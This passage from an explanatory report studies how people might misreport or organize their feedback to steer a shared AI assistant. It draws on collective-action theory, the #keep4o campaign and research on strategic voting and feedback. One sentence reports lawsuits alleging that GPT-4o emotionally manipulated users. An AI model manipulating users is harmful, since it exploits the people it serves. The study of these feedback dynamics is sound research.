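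The researchers chose which two votes to remove after seeing all the data, so their result doesn't show that any two visitors could have changed the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have made no difference. The two versions of GPT-4 must also have been nearly tied for two votes to change their order.

A near-tie matters less when a developer uses the scores for training than when they determine places on a leaderboard. Suppose one answer goes from 0.01 points behind another to 0.01 points ahead. On a leaderboard, the two swap places. In training, the effect depends on β, which multiplies each score in the earlier formula, so a larger β means a harder push toward high scores. The odds of giving the first answer instead of the second rise by about 2% when β is 1 and by about 22% when β is 10.

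## Judging which groups will organize

A thousand people who all report the same way can decide a close vote among a million users, but first someone has to find them, settle on a demand and get them to act. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that most large groups never organize, even when every member wants the same thing.

Olson's argument concerns benefits that a group can't withhold from members who did nothing to obtain them. A change to a shared AI is such a benefit. If a campaign for a more cautious assistant succeeds, users who ignored the campaign get the same assistant as those who worked on it. Each user can therefore reason that if enough others do the work, she will benefit anyway, and if they don't, her own effort won't be enough. If most users reason this way, nobody campaigns, which is known as the free-rider problem.

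Free riding is milder in small groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example of two neighbors who agree to drain a meadow they share. Each can see that the project ends if he drops out. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage the same thing, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Olson gives a condition for one member to pay for everything herself. If V is the benefit to the whole group, F is her fraction of it and C is the cost, she gains by paying whenever

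F × V > C.

In a group of ten equal members, F is a tenth, so the benefit to the group must be more than ten times the cost, and in a group of a million it must be more than a million times. Groups with unequal members are more likely to organize, because one member's share may be large enough for her to act alone. The others then benefit at her expense, a tendency Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

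Olson argued that large groups need either coercion or selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive, to organize. For example, a union can make membership compulsory, and a professional association can offer members cheap insurance. He concluded that large lobbies usually get their members and power as a by-product of these other activities.

### A thousand sellers and a million users

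Suppose an assistant warns people that a herbal remedy probably doesn't work. If the warning disappeared, the largest of 1,000 sellers would earn an extra $30,000 and the others $500 each. A million users would each waste $1 on the remedy. Either side could get its way by spending $20,000 to organize enough ratings, if the other side did nothing.

| | Sellers | Users |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
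| Typical stake | $500 | $1 |
| Largest stake | $30,000 | $1 |
| Total stake | $529,500 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost per person if everyone paid equally | $20 | 2 cents |

The largest seller can pay for the whole campaign, including recruiting the other 999 sellers, and still come out $10,000 ahead. No user would spend $20,000 to save $1. The users have almost twice as much at stake in total, and each could protect $1 for 2 cents, a better return than the sellers' $500 for $20. The users lose because nobody has a reason to organize the collection.

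This result depends on the largest seller. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 sellers stood to gain $500, and that each $20 contribution raised the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. A contribution would then bring the contributor only 50 cents on average, so a self-interested seller would keep her $20. But if the sellers already paid dues to a trade association for other reasons, the association could spend $20,000 of that money on the campaign.

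The free-rider problem therefore protects a shared AI from large, diffuse majorities, because a million users who would slightly prefer bolder answers are unlikely to coordinate to exaggerate their dislike of cautious ones. It also leaves the AI exposed to small groups with concentrated interests, because the people who would each lose a little if such a group succeeded don't organize against it. Such a group may deserve to win. Patients who depend on drug warnings, for example, have more at stake than users who find the warnings tedious.

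The protection applies only to misreporting that requires organization. When a developer averages people's ratings, each user has her own reason to exaggerate, and a majority can shift the result without coordinating.

### When large groups succeed

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988) argue that Olson's conclusion about size holds clearly only if the cost of a benefit rises with the number of people who share it. Often the cost doesn't rise; lobbying for a tax loophole, for example, may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand do. A potential contributor then has no reason to care how many others will benefit, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody willing to pay.

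If one person in a hundred would pay the full cost, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has about a 63% chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one. Larger groups can also need fewer contributors. In another of Oliver and Marwell's examples, computer users want to buy a $125 program and are willing to give $5 each on average. If each would give exactly $5, 25 of them must contribute. If a few are willing to give much more than the rest, the cost can be covered by the 15 most generous people in a group of 100, the 9 most generous in a group of 1,000, or the 7 most generous in a group of 10,000. Oliver and Marwell call these people the critical mass.

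This weakens the example of the herbal remedy, which assumed that every user would lose exactly $1. In a real population, a few users might have a relative whom the remedy had harmed. If one user in 100,000 cared enough to run a campaign, a million users would include about ten of them, while 1,000 users would probably include none.

How far the objection applies to a shared AI depends on what the campaign has to do. Persuading a developer's staff to change a written rule takes about the same effort however many people use the assistant, but outvoting other users takes more effort as their number grows, because it requires a larger coalition. Large groups should therefore find it easier to organize public pressure than to gather enough ratings to overturn a clear majority.

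The ten users who care most must also find each other. Oliver and Marwell argue that social ties matter more than the size of the group. The people a planned expressway would harm live near one another, along its path. Users with the same complaint about an AI may live on different continents, but a single online forum can connect them.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom questioned whether people need outside coercion or private rewards to cooperate. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations under their own rules. Members watched one another and usually punished a first offense lightly. She also pointed to laboratory experiments in which people put around half their money into a common fund, even though each would have earned more by giving nothing. Many people cooperate as long as they see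 others doing so, so it matters whether members can see what others do. The regulars on a forum can see who has posted in support of a campaign, but not who has pressed thumbs-down on an answer.

Taking part online also takes almost no effort. Oliver and Marwell give the example of a power cut, which someone nearly always reports even though everyone could leave the call to a neighbor. When a cut affects more people, the company gets more calls, although a smaller proportion of those affected may call. Rating an answer is even easier than making a phone call, so a user saves very little effort by leaving it to others.

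But before clicking, the million users would have to learn that the warning was in danger and which answers to rate, and most people won't look into that with only $1 at stake. Unless their AI assistants look into it for them, easy participation mainly helps people who are already paying attention.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without notice. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested on Reddit and on X, using the hashtag #keep4o on the latter. Within a day, Sam Altman wrote that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). By August 12 all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty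 of notice" before any future removal.

The visible campaign was tiny compared with ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14. They came from 381 accounts, or about one for every two million users. The count leaves out Reddit and other languages, but even a hundred times as many protesters would have been about 1 user in 18,000.

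The ten most active of these accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so they would have had 28% of the votes if a developer had counted each post as a vote. One account wrote 79 posts, while more than half posted only once. By the formula for the effective number of raters, the 381 accounts were equivalent to about 73 equally active ones. Ratings may be less concentrated than posts, since clicking a button takes less effort than writing.

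The campaigners appear to have wanted what they openly asked for. About 27% of the posts expressed a companion-like attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, though Lai cautions that people write social media posts for an audience and may play up their grief or outrage. The episode is evidence that a small group can be pivotal, but it doesn't show that anyone misreported a preference.

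OpenAI (2026) credited the campaign, saying it had restored GPT-4o after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users" (Pro is the more expensive plan). Restoring an optional model took little away from other users, so they had little reason to resist. The company also said this feedback had directly shaped the personality of two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This second case is closer to the problem of a shared AI, because people who had never complained also used those models.

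In the same announcement, on January 29, 2026, OpenAI said it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people, using a possibly low estimate of 100 million daily users. The percentage probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o because, as campaigners pointed out, free users couldn't select it and ChatGPT kept switching paying users back to GPT-5.

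The second campaign was better organized. Users planned protests on an existing Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. A petition had 21,900 signatures by mid-February, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Wu counted 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, with activity peaking around the February retirement.

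OpenAI retired the model on schedule anyway. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), covers the campaign since then. Some 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters at the end of February. Campaigners had begun asking the company to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. In July a coalition added that OpenAI should at least promise not to delete them. By October the petition had 23,930 signatures and OpenAI had not replied. QbitAI describes the return of GPT-4o in August 2025 as the movement's only victory.

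The campaign was louder in February than in August, so the number of protesters can't explain why it succeeded only in August. In August the removal was a day old and easy to reverse, and it was part of a launch that Altman admitted the company had botched (Roytburg, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, 2025). By February OpenAI could offer newer models with adjustable warmth and point to the low usage figure. It also faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users. A small group is more likely to be pivotal when the developer has little reason to refuse.

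Olson's theory explains why the protesters were people with a lot to lose while most other users stayed out of it. It doesn't explain as well why thousands of them took part without being paid or forced to. Oliver and Marwell's account fits better, since a few very committed people did much of the work, they could find each other easily, and joining in took almost no effort for the others.

### Questions to ask about a feedback process

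Three questions help predict whether a group will organize to influence a particular process.

1. Who stands to gain or lose a lot? The largest individual stakes matter more than the average. Companies whose products an assistant recommends are obvious candidates, and so are people who depend on it every day and have no good substitute. Paid raters may care little about the result themselves, but someone who does care could pay them.

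2. Do those people already have an organization, and can it reach the people who report? A trade association, a church or a busy forum has already done the work of bringing people together. Suppose an association's members make up 1% of an assistant's users. If anyone can submit ratings, the association can ask all of them to take part. If the developer instead picks 1,000 users at random, only about ten of them will be members, and the association can't add more.

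3. Can the group see results? Everyone noticed when GPT-4o disappeared from a menu, and everyone noticed when it came back. Few people would notice an assistant becoming slightly less cautious about medicines, so organizers would struggle to raise the alarm or to show supporters that their ratings had worked. Organizers also need to see who has contributed if they want to reward helpers or shame free riders. A developer can make that harder by keeping individual reports private, as long as members can't prove how they voted by sending the organizers a screenshot.

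## Reading the measured rates of strategic voting

Most people who use an assistant will never join a campaign to change it, but some may misreport on their own. Elections provide the best evidence of how many might do so, because researchers have studied them for decades and a single vote almost never decides the result.

Counting false votes is hard because a ballot doesn't show what the voter wanted. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) cites a proof that the votes in any single election could all be honest under some set of preferences. Researchers can ask people what they prefer, but Spenkuch also cites research in which estimates of strategic voting differed by a factor of seven depending on the survey's design. The most useful studies therefore rely on a feature of an election that separates what people want from how they vote.

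### Instrumental and expressive voting

An instrumental voter votes to change the result, while an expressive voter votes for the satisfaction of stating a view, much as a fan buys a ticket to support a team. Stephenson, Aldrich and Blais (2018) describe both accounts in *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting* and credit Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, among others, with developing the expressive one into a full theory of elections.

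The earlier example of risky medical questions shows how the predictions differ. A rater likes *refuse* best, *caution* next and *answer* least, and the option with the most votes wins. Let s be the value she puts on *caution*, on a scale where *refuse* is worth 1 and *answer* is worth 0. If *refuse* is so far behind that it is very unlikely to tie with *caution*, an instrumental voter should switch to *caution* whenever

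s > (chance of deciding between *refuse* and *answer*) / (chance of deciding between *caution* and *answer*).

Suppose the first chance is 1 in 1,000,000 and the second is 1 in 10,000. The ratio is 0.01, so she should switch unless *caution* is worth less than a hundredth of what *refuse* is worth to her. If a larger electorate makes both chances a hundred times smaller, the ratio stays the same. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the size of these chances matters for whether to vote at all, but only their ratio matters to someone already voting. A purely instrumental voter would therefore abandon a hopeless favorite even with a million other voters.

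A purely expressive voter would never do so, because she gets her satisfaction from voting for *refuse*, whoever wins.

Most people probably have both motives, so the number of voters matters again. Suppose *refuse* is worth $1,000 to the rater, *caution* is worth $500, and voting for anything but her favorite bothers her as much as losing a cent. With the chances above, switching gains her about 4.9 cents, so she switches. In an electorate a hundred times larger, switching gains her only a twentieth of a cent, so she votes honestly. If everyone even slightly prefers to vote honestly, we should expect almost nobody to vote strategically in a large electorate.

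Stephenson and colleagues point out that voters who favor one of the two strongest options vote the same way whether they are instrumental or expressive. When there are three options, these voters make up at least two thirds of the total, so only the remaining third or less can provide evidence for either account.

### Strategic voters who vote for their favorite

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters in a Japanese general election were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for a candidate other than their first choice. The figures differ because Kawai and Watanabe count a voter as strategic if she chooses as though her vote will decide the election, and such a voter usually has no reason to abandon a favorite who might win.

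The estimates come from comparing similar towns in different electoral districts. For example, if everyone votes honestly, two similar liberal towns should vote alike, even if one is in a liberal district and the other is in a conservative district where the liberal candidate can't win. If the second town gives many more votes to the centrist, some of its liberals are probably voting strategically. The estimates are ranges because the statistical model allows voters to hold many different beliefs about who might win.

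The abstract gives the smaller figure as a share of strategic voters, but the text of a 2010 draft, whose abstract has the same wording, gives it as a share of all voters. The choice makes little difference here, since 4.2% of the highest estimate of strategic voters would be 3.6% of all voters.

Even a few percent of votes being strategic can change many results. In that draft, Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 2.4% to 5.5% of votes went to a candidate who wasn't the voter's favorite. They calculated that if everyone had voted honestly, one party would have won 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats they studied, and another would have won 20 to 45 fewer. The effect was this large because many races were close.

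### Abandoning a candidate who can't win

In German national elections, each person casts two votes. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its share of seats in parliament, so nearly everyone does best by voting for the party she wants to strengthen. The candidate vote elects a local representative, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A supporter of a small party therefore has a reason to cast her list vote honestly but give her candidate vote to someone other than her favorite.

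Spenkuch compared the two votes across polling precincts in the 2005 and 2009 elections. Suppose a small party gets 10% of list votes in one precinct and 20% in another. Its local candidate's share would also be ten points higher in the second precinct if all the party's supporters stayed loyal, but only 6.5 points higher if 35% of them deserted. From such differences, Spenkuch estimated that candidates with no realistic chance of winning lost about 35% of their party's supporters.

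There can be other explanations, such as a candidate being less popular than her party, but Spenkuch compared precincts within the same district, where the candidates were the same. Voters were also more likely to desert their party's candidate if they had an acceptable alternative, and they tended to switch to the candidate of a likely coalition partner. Without strategic voting, about one district in ten would have had a different winner, though many of these changes would have canceled out in the national totals.

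A 2005 election in Dresden tested whether people would vote against their own party to help it. A candidate's death eleven days before the national election delayed voting in one district, so its nearly 220,000 eligible voters went to the polls two weeks after everyone else, knowing the results elsewhere. Spenkuch (2012), in *Please Don't Vote for Me*, explains that the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the main center-right party, would lose a seat if it won more than about 41,000 list votes in the district. Above that number, rounding would transfer one of its list seats from another state to Saxony, which includes Dresden. The transfer would gain the CDU nothing in Saxony, because it had already won more seats there through local races than its list votes would give it, even with the extra seat.

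The CDU had won 49,638 list votes in the district three years earlier, but this time it won 38,208 and avoided the loss. Spenkuch compared the district with the rest of Saxony in the elections before, during and after the by-election. The perverse incentive had apparently reduced the CDU's share of the list vote by about 3.6 percentage points. Some of its supporters stayed home and others voted for its usual coalition partner, while some supporters of a rival party seem to have voted for the CDU to hurt it.

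Spenkuch estimated that at least 12% of eligible voters reacted strategically, though his 2013 paper puts the lower bound at 9%. These figures include people who stayed home, so they aren't rates of false voting. The press had also covered the race intensely, and the parties had campaigned on how to split the two votes. Even so, tens of thousands of people responded to an obscure rounding rule, though none of them could expect to decide the outcome.

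If German voters were purely instrumental, nearly all supporters of a candidate who can't win would desert that candidate, and if they were purely expressive, none would. A mix of the two types could explain the measured rate of 35%, but *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) found that neither account explains the main patterns in German voting and that people don't divide neatly into honest and strategic types. The same person may vote strategically when a lot seems to be at stake and honestly when it doesn't.

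### Staying with a third candidate

French elections show how many people remain loyal to their favorite candidate. In parliamentary and local elections, the top two candidates from the first round advance to a runoff. A third can join them only with votes from more than 12.5% of registered citizens. Pons and Tricaud (2018), in *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, compared races around this threshold, where it is close to luck whether a third candidate qualifies.

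The third candidate's presence raised turnout by 7.8 points and reduced the top two candidates' vote share by 6.9 points, according to *Expressive voting and its consequences*, a summary from the French policy institute IPP. The rise in turnout suggests that many of the third candidate's supporters would otherwise not have voted for anyone. The 6.9-point drop is more informative because it represents people who would have chosen between the top two if they had to, but who gave up their influence over which of those two won to vote for someone with little chance of winning.

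This mostly hurt the top-two candidate who was ideologically closer to the third, and who lost because of it in 19.2% of the elections. Pons and Tricaud conclude that these voters cared more about expressing their preference than about defeating the candidate they liked least. Some of them may have been trying to influence a later election, for example by showing a party how much support it had. Either way, a developer can't assume that people will misreport whenever honesty works against them.

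### Opportunity and action in Britain

*From strategic voters to strategic options* (Fieldhouse and Fisher, 2026) separates the opportunity to vote strategically from the decision to do it. It uses surveys of more than 60,000 voters in the British general elections of 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2024. Respondents rated how much they liked each party and how likely it was to win locally. A party counted as a strategic option if it wasn't the voter's favorite but was better placed than the favorite to defeat a party the voter liked less. For example, Labour is a strategic option for a Green supporter who prefers Labour to the Conservatives and thinks only those two parties can win.

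About 28% of voters had such an option, and 39% of those used it, so strategic votes made up 10.9% of all votes. Both shares varied by year. In 2015, 27% had an option and only a quarter of them used it. In 2019, about half of those with an option used it. In 2024, a record 36% had an option, and strategic votes reached 14.7% of the total.

These figures are based on people's stated preferences and don't establish anyone's motive. Only 36% of those who voted for a strategic option said they really preferred another party that couldn't win. Many others said they had voted for the best party, although they had rated another party higher. Fieldhouse and Fisher suggest that people can get so used to voting strategically that they no longer think of it as strategic.

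The measured rate also depends on how many options a study includes. When Fieldhouse and Fisher considered only the three leading parties in each constituency, they found that just 5.7% of votes were strategic. Nearly half of all strategic voters preferred the Greens, who were often not among those three. A developer that offers users only three versions of an assistant may likewise miss people who prefer a fourth but have given up on getting it.

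### Why the rates differ

| What researchers measured | Where | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Willing to vote strategically | Japan | All voters | 63.4–84.9% |
| Had a reason to | Britain, 2015–2024 | All voters | 28% |
| Did so when they had a reason | Britain, 2015–2024 | Voters with a strategic option | 39% |
| Abandoned a favorite who couldn't win | Germany, 2005 and 2009 | Supporters of such candidates | About 35% |
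| Reacted to a reversed incentive | Dresden, 2005 | Eligible voters | At least 9% |
| Cast a non-favorite vote | Japan | All voters | 1.4–4.2% |
| Voted for a strategic option | Britain, 2015–2024 | All votes | 10.9% |
| Top two candidates' loss to a third | French runoffs | Vote share | 6.9 points |

The share of voters willing to vote strategically, the share with a reason to, and the share who do are different quantities. Many voters can be willing while few cast false votes, because most people's favorites are in contention. With three options, at most a third of voters favor the weakest. If 35% of them desert it, at most about 12% of all votes go to a non-favorite, and fewer if the weakest option has little support. The French figure is also consistent with a German desertion rate of 35%, meaning about 65% stay loyal.

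These distinctions don't fully explain why willingness to vote strategically seems so much higher in Japan than in Germany. Spenkuch's 35% is itself an estimate of the share of strategic voters, because all strategic voters should desert a hopeless candidate. The two countries may differ, but some of the gap may also come from the methods. Kawai and Watanabe inferred people's preferences from the makeup of their towns, whereas Spenkuch observed a second vote. The German figure is therefore probably the better guide to how people behave when they have a clear reason to switch.

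The rate of strategic voting also doesn't determine how much it matters. *The dynamics of strategic voting* (2024) cites research that found similar rates of strategic voting in the British elections of 1997 and 2001, but a larger effect on the result in 1997.

### Recent elections and the people who vote strategically

Other estimates for Britain's 2024 election are a little higher than Fieldhouse and Fisher's. The *2024 General Election Impact Report*, by the campaign group Best for Britain, puts tactical voting, the usual British name for strategic voting, at 17%. The group ran a website recommending whom to vote for, so it had an interest in reporting a high number. Election Analysis' *Tactical voting* cites a poll in which 19% intended to vote mainly to keep a party out, but some of them may have been voting for their favorite anyway.

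The evidence for 2026 comes from polls and by-elections, because there was no general election that year. YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in February 2026* (2026) calls tactical voting commonplace and says that recent by-elections suggest it is now happening on both the left and the right. YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in September 2026?* (2026) reports that more people were willing to vote tactically for Labour by the autumn.

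Right-wing voters had behaved differently two years earlier, in the 2024 UK election. Miori and Green, in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, found that many Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters voted for each other's party where it had the better chance, especially if they expected a close race. Supporters of the Conservatives and of Reform UK, a party further to the right, rarely did this, even though 72% of Reform supporters ranked the Conservatives second. So a group's past honesty may not reliably predict what it will do next.

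Some of these voters were also wrong about who could win. About 16.5% of Miori and Green's respondents thought their local race was between Labour and the Liberal Democrats, but only 1.3% lived in seats where those parties finished in the top two. Such mistakes may become more common, because the last result is now often a poor guide to the next contest. Survation's *Who's in Second Place?* (2026) estimates that Labour and the Conservatives would now be the top two in 10% of seats, down from almost half in 2024.

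Differences between voters matter because those who vote strategically get more influence from the same ballot. In *Who votes more strategically?*, Eggers and Vivyan (2019) studied the British elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. For each voter, they estimated how much she would gain or lose from the expected result by voting for the best candidate other than her favorite, in terms of that result, instead of voting honestly. They then measured how much more often people cast such a vote when it would help them than when it wouldn't.

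Older people voted more strategically than younger people, and richer people more than poorer people. Education made little difference, so difficulty understanding the voting system may not be the main obstacle to strategic voting. There was some evidence that older voters took a more pragmatic view of voting. The age and income gaps were smaller than the gaps in turnout, but they favored the same groups. Even when the incentive was largest, only about half of voters cast the best strategic vote.

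### What people do when they know how others voted

In an election, people can use polls to guess which candidates have a chance. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2008) tested in a laboratory how much such information matters under Borda count, the rule that pooled comparisons of AI answers can resemble. They put 144 people into committees of three. Each member gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four options, and the option with the most points won. Participants earned more money if an option they ranked higher won.

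One member, A, knew the other two members' preferences. The others knew only their own. If everyone was honest, A's second choice won, but A could make her first choice win by burying the second:

| A's points for a, b, c, d | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Total for d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Buries b: 4, 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Supports b: 3, 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

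When A knew only the others' preferences, in 11% of cases in one version of the experiment and 17% in another she used a lie that would have helped her if the others had voted honestly. When she also saw how they had voted, she manipulated the result in 50% and 52% of the cases where she could.

Burying b was risky if A hadn't seen the other votes, because it left a only one point ahead. An unexpected vote could then make c win, and A would lose more than she had hoped to gain. In 47% of cases, A misreported in the opposite direction and gave b more points than her true preferences warranted, usually to secure her second choice rather than her favorite. A developer who tested only for burying would have missed these cases.

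About a quarter of the members who knew only their own preferences also voted dishonestly, even though they had no good way to tell which lie would help. Kube and Puppe suspect that some people who take part in experiments want to do something more interesting than state their true preferences.

Information doesn't always have this effect. In a randomized experiment in Stephenson and colleagues' book, telling people how strong the parties were made no difference to strategic voting. Knowing exactly how two other people voted is much more useful than knowing roughly how a large electorate will vote.

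### Applying the rates to feedback on an AI

The election studies weaken the negligibility argument's claim that people won't bother to misreport when their influence is tiny. Many voters abandon their favorites in electorates so large that even a slight preference for honesty should outweigh the expected gain from voting strategically. They may be following a simple rule such as "don't waste your vote" without calculating that gain, and a user could just as easily follow a rule such as "rate harshly if you want change".

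Only 10.9% of British votes were strategic, partly because most voters had no strategic option, so a developer shouldn't expect the same share of its raters to misreport. When raters choose between two behaviors by majority rule, none of them has a reason to lie, and the expected rate is close to zero. If the developer instead averages ratings on a scale, nearly everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Among British voters who had a reason to vote strategically, 39% did, which is a more relevant starting point for that case.

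The difference matters in the earlier example, where 70% of users want a boldness of 0.6, 30% want 0.2, and honest reports average 0.48. If 10.9% of each group reports the nearest end of the scale instead, the average rises to about 0.50, and if 39% do, it rises to about 0.57. Real rates under averaging could be far from both 10.9% and 39%, since Puppe and Rollmann found almost universal exaggeration in the laboratory and hardly any in their campus vote.

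Several differences between elections and AI feedback make the rates harder to transfer.

Developers don't publish polls of how other people are rating. A rater who wants to abandon a hopeless option therefore has little idea which options are hopeless, and Kube and Puppe's results suggest that this will keep many people from trying to rate strategically. Not knowing how others rate is less of an obstacle to exaggerating on a scale, where a user mainly needs to know which way she wants the assistant to move.

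Most users also don't know whether a company averages their ratings, turns them into comparisons or ignores them. In Dresden, by contrast, German newspapers and parties could explain the situation because the electoral law was public. Some strategic users will give up, and others will guess the rule wrong and misreport in ways that don't help them. These misreports still distort the result, so a low rate of successful manipulation doesn't mean that the data are accurate.

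People vote every few years, but they can rate an assistant several times a day. Repetition helped Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory participants learn to exaggerate, but they saw results quickly. A user may wait months for a new model and have no way to tell whether her ratings affected it.

Finally, ratings carry no civic norm of honesty like the one many people attach to voting, and the expressive motive may work differently. In an election, the most satisfying vote is usually an honest one for the candidate a person likes best. On a rating scale, an annoyed user may find it more satisfying to click "terrible" than "slightly overconfident". If she only wants to vent, she isn't misreporting strategically, but her rating moves the average as far as a calculated one would and could pull the AI away from users' honest preferences.

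## What people do when they know an AI is learning from them

Some people will give up money to change how an AI behaves, even if only strangers will deal with it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, but many people turn down offers below about $3.

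In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The first group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the second, but there was no clear difference for higher offers. The test statistics imply a modest gap on low offers of about 0.36 standard deviations.

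These trainers may have been hoping for better offers in the later session. In a second experiment, with 335 people, the researchers therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected low offers about as often as people training the AI for themselves. The gaps between the trainers and the control group were larger than in the first experiment, at 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

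Rejecting unfair offers cost the trainers very little. The researchers paid each participant 5% of her earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost her 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted more unfair offers when the stakes were higher.

The change in behavior also outlasted the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, a 2024 paper by Treiman, Ho and Kool, reports five experiments in which former trainers kept rejecting unfair offers more often after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained an AI. They returned two or three days after the first session, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The later rejections can't have been attempts to steer the AI, so they were probably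 habit. A developer therefore can't count on people returning to their ordinary behavior just because it announces that it has stopped collecting data.

Other evidence suggests that a personal stake does matter. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) found that people who knew their choices would train an algorithm that affected a later group's payoffs made more egalitarian choices during training, but only if the algorithm might later harm them too. The results may conflict because the tasks differ, since rejecting a bad offer also punishes whoever made it.

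Most users of a real assistant get no reminder that it is learning from them, beyond a notice that few people read. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) let some participants choose whether to allow AI training and whether to read how the training would use their choices. Most allowed it without reading the details, and they behaved much like people who didn't know about the training. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers, but they had chosen to read, so they may have cared more about fairness to begin with. If attentive users also rate answers more often, a small number of them could still supply many of the altered reports.

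### Adapting to what the algorithm measures

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's feedback depends on what they think an algorithm pays attention to. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told a random half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what music people in general like.

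Before the second session, the researchers also randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third no explanation. The player actually picked songs at random, so the algorithm couldn't have caused any differences between the groups.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, and those who thought listening time mattered most rated 6.4. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and they skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. This second effect was larger among people who often used music platforms, who presumably had more to gain from good recommendations.

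The group that was told about listening time rated three fewer songs than the group that got no explanation, although its instructions never mentioned ratings. So although participants may have been trying to please the researchers, that can't explain all of their behavior.

Cen and colleagues were surprised that the description of the algorithm didn't clearly matter more to people who expected recommendations. It should have mattered more to them if people adapted only to improve their own recommendations. Participants who thought they were contributing to a picture of general taste are the closest match to users of a shared AI, and they seem to have adapted too. They may have wanted the algorithm to understand them.

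The experiment also can't show how many ratings were false, because the researchers didn't know which songs people enjoyed. The clearest examples of false ratings come from a survey afterward. One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Others said they avoided "liking" songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones.

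In a study by Cen and colleagues, about 47% of participants described adjusting their behavior to influence algorithms on real platforms, 28% described no such behavior, and the other answers were unclear. ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points, so the 47% is a rough figure. The question also gave examples of such behavior, which may have encouraged people to report it. Some of the behavior they described, such as private browsing and keeping several accounts, hides a preference without misstating it.

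These habits could mislead a developer that compares two versions of an assistant by counting thumbs-up. Cen and colleagues point out that people may click "like" more under a new algorithm because they are trying to improve it.

### Three motives for changing what an AI learns

The participant who "liked" a song they hated was trying to improve their personal feed. That motive gives people no reason to misreport to an AI that is the same for everyone. But users who wrongly believe that their ratings adjust only their own assistant might still keep the habit, and their ratings would then affect everyone's assistant.

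People who rejected unfair offers on behalf of strangers were probably teaching the AI what they thought was right. This can influence a shared model, but it isn't necessarily misreporting. Lauren Treiman, who led the ultimatum-game studies, gave GovTech the example of people who drive extra carefully because they are training a self-driving car. A driver who often runs yellow lights may still want the car to stop at them. If she stops while training it, she accurately shows how she wants it to behave. She misleads the developer only if the developer is trying to learn how people normally drive. The developer may need to know that, because stopping could be dangerous where everyone else speeds up.

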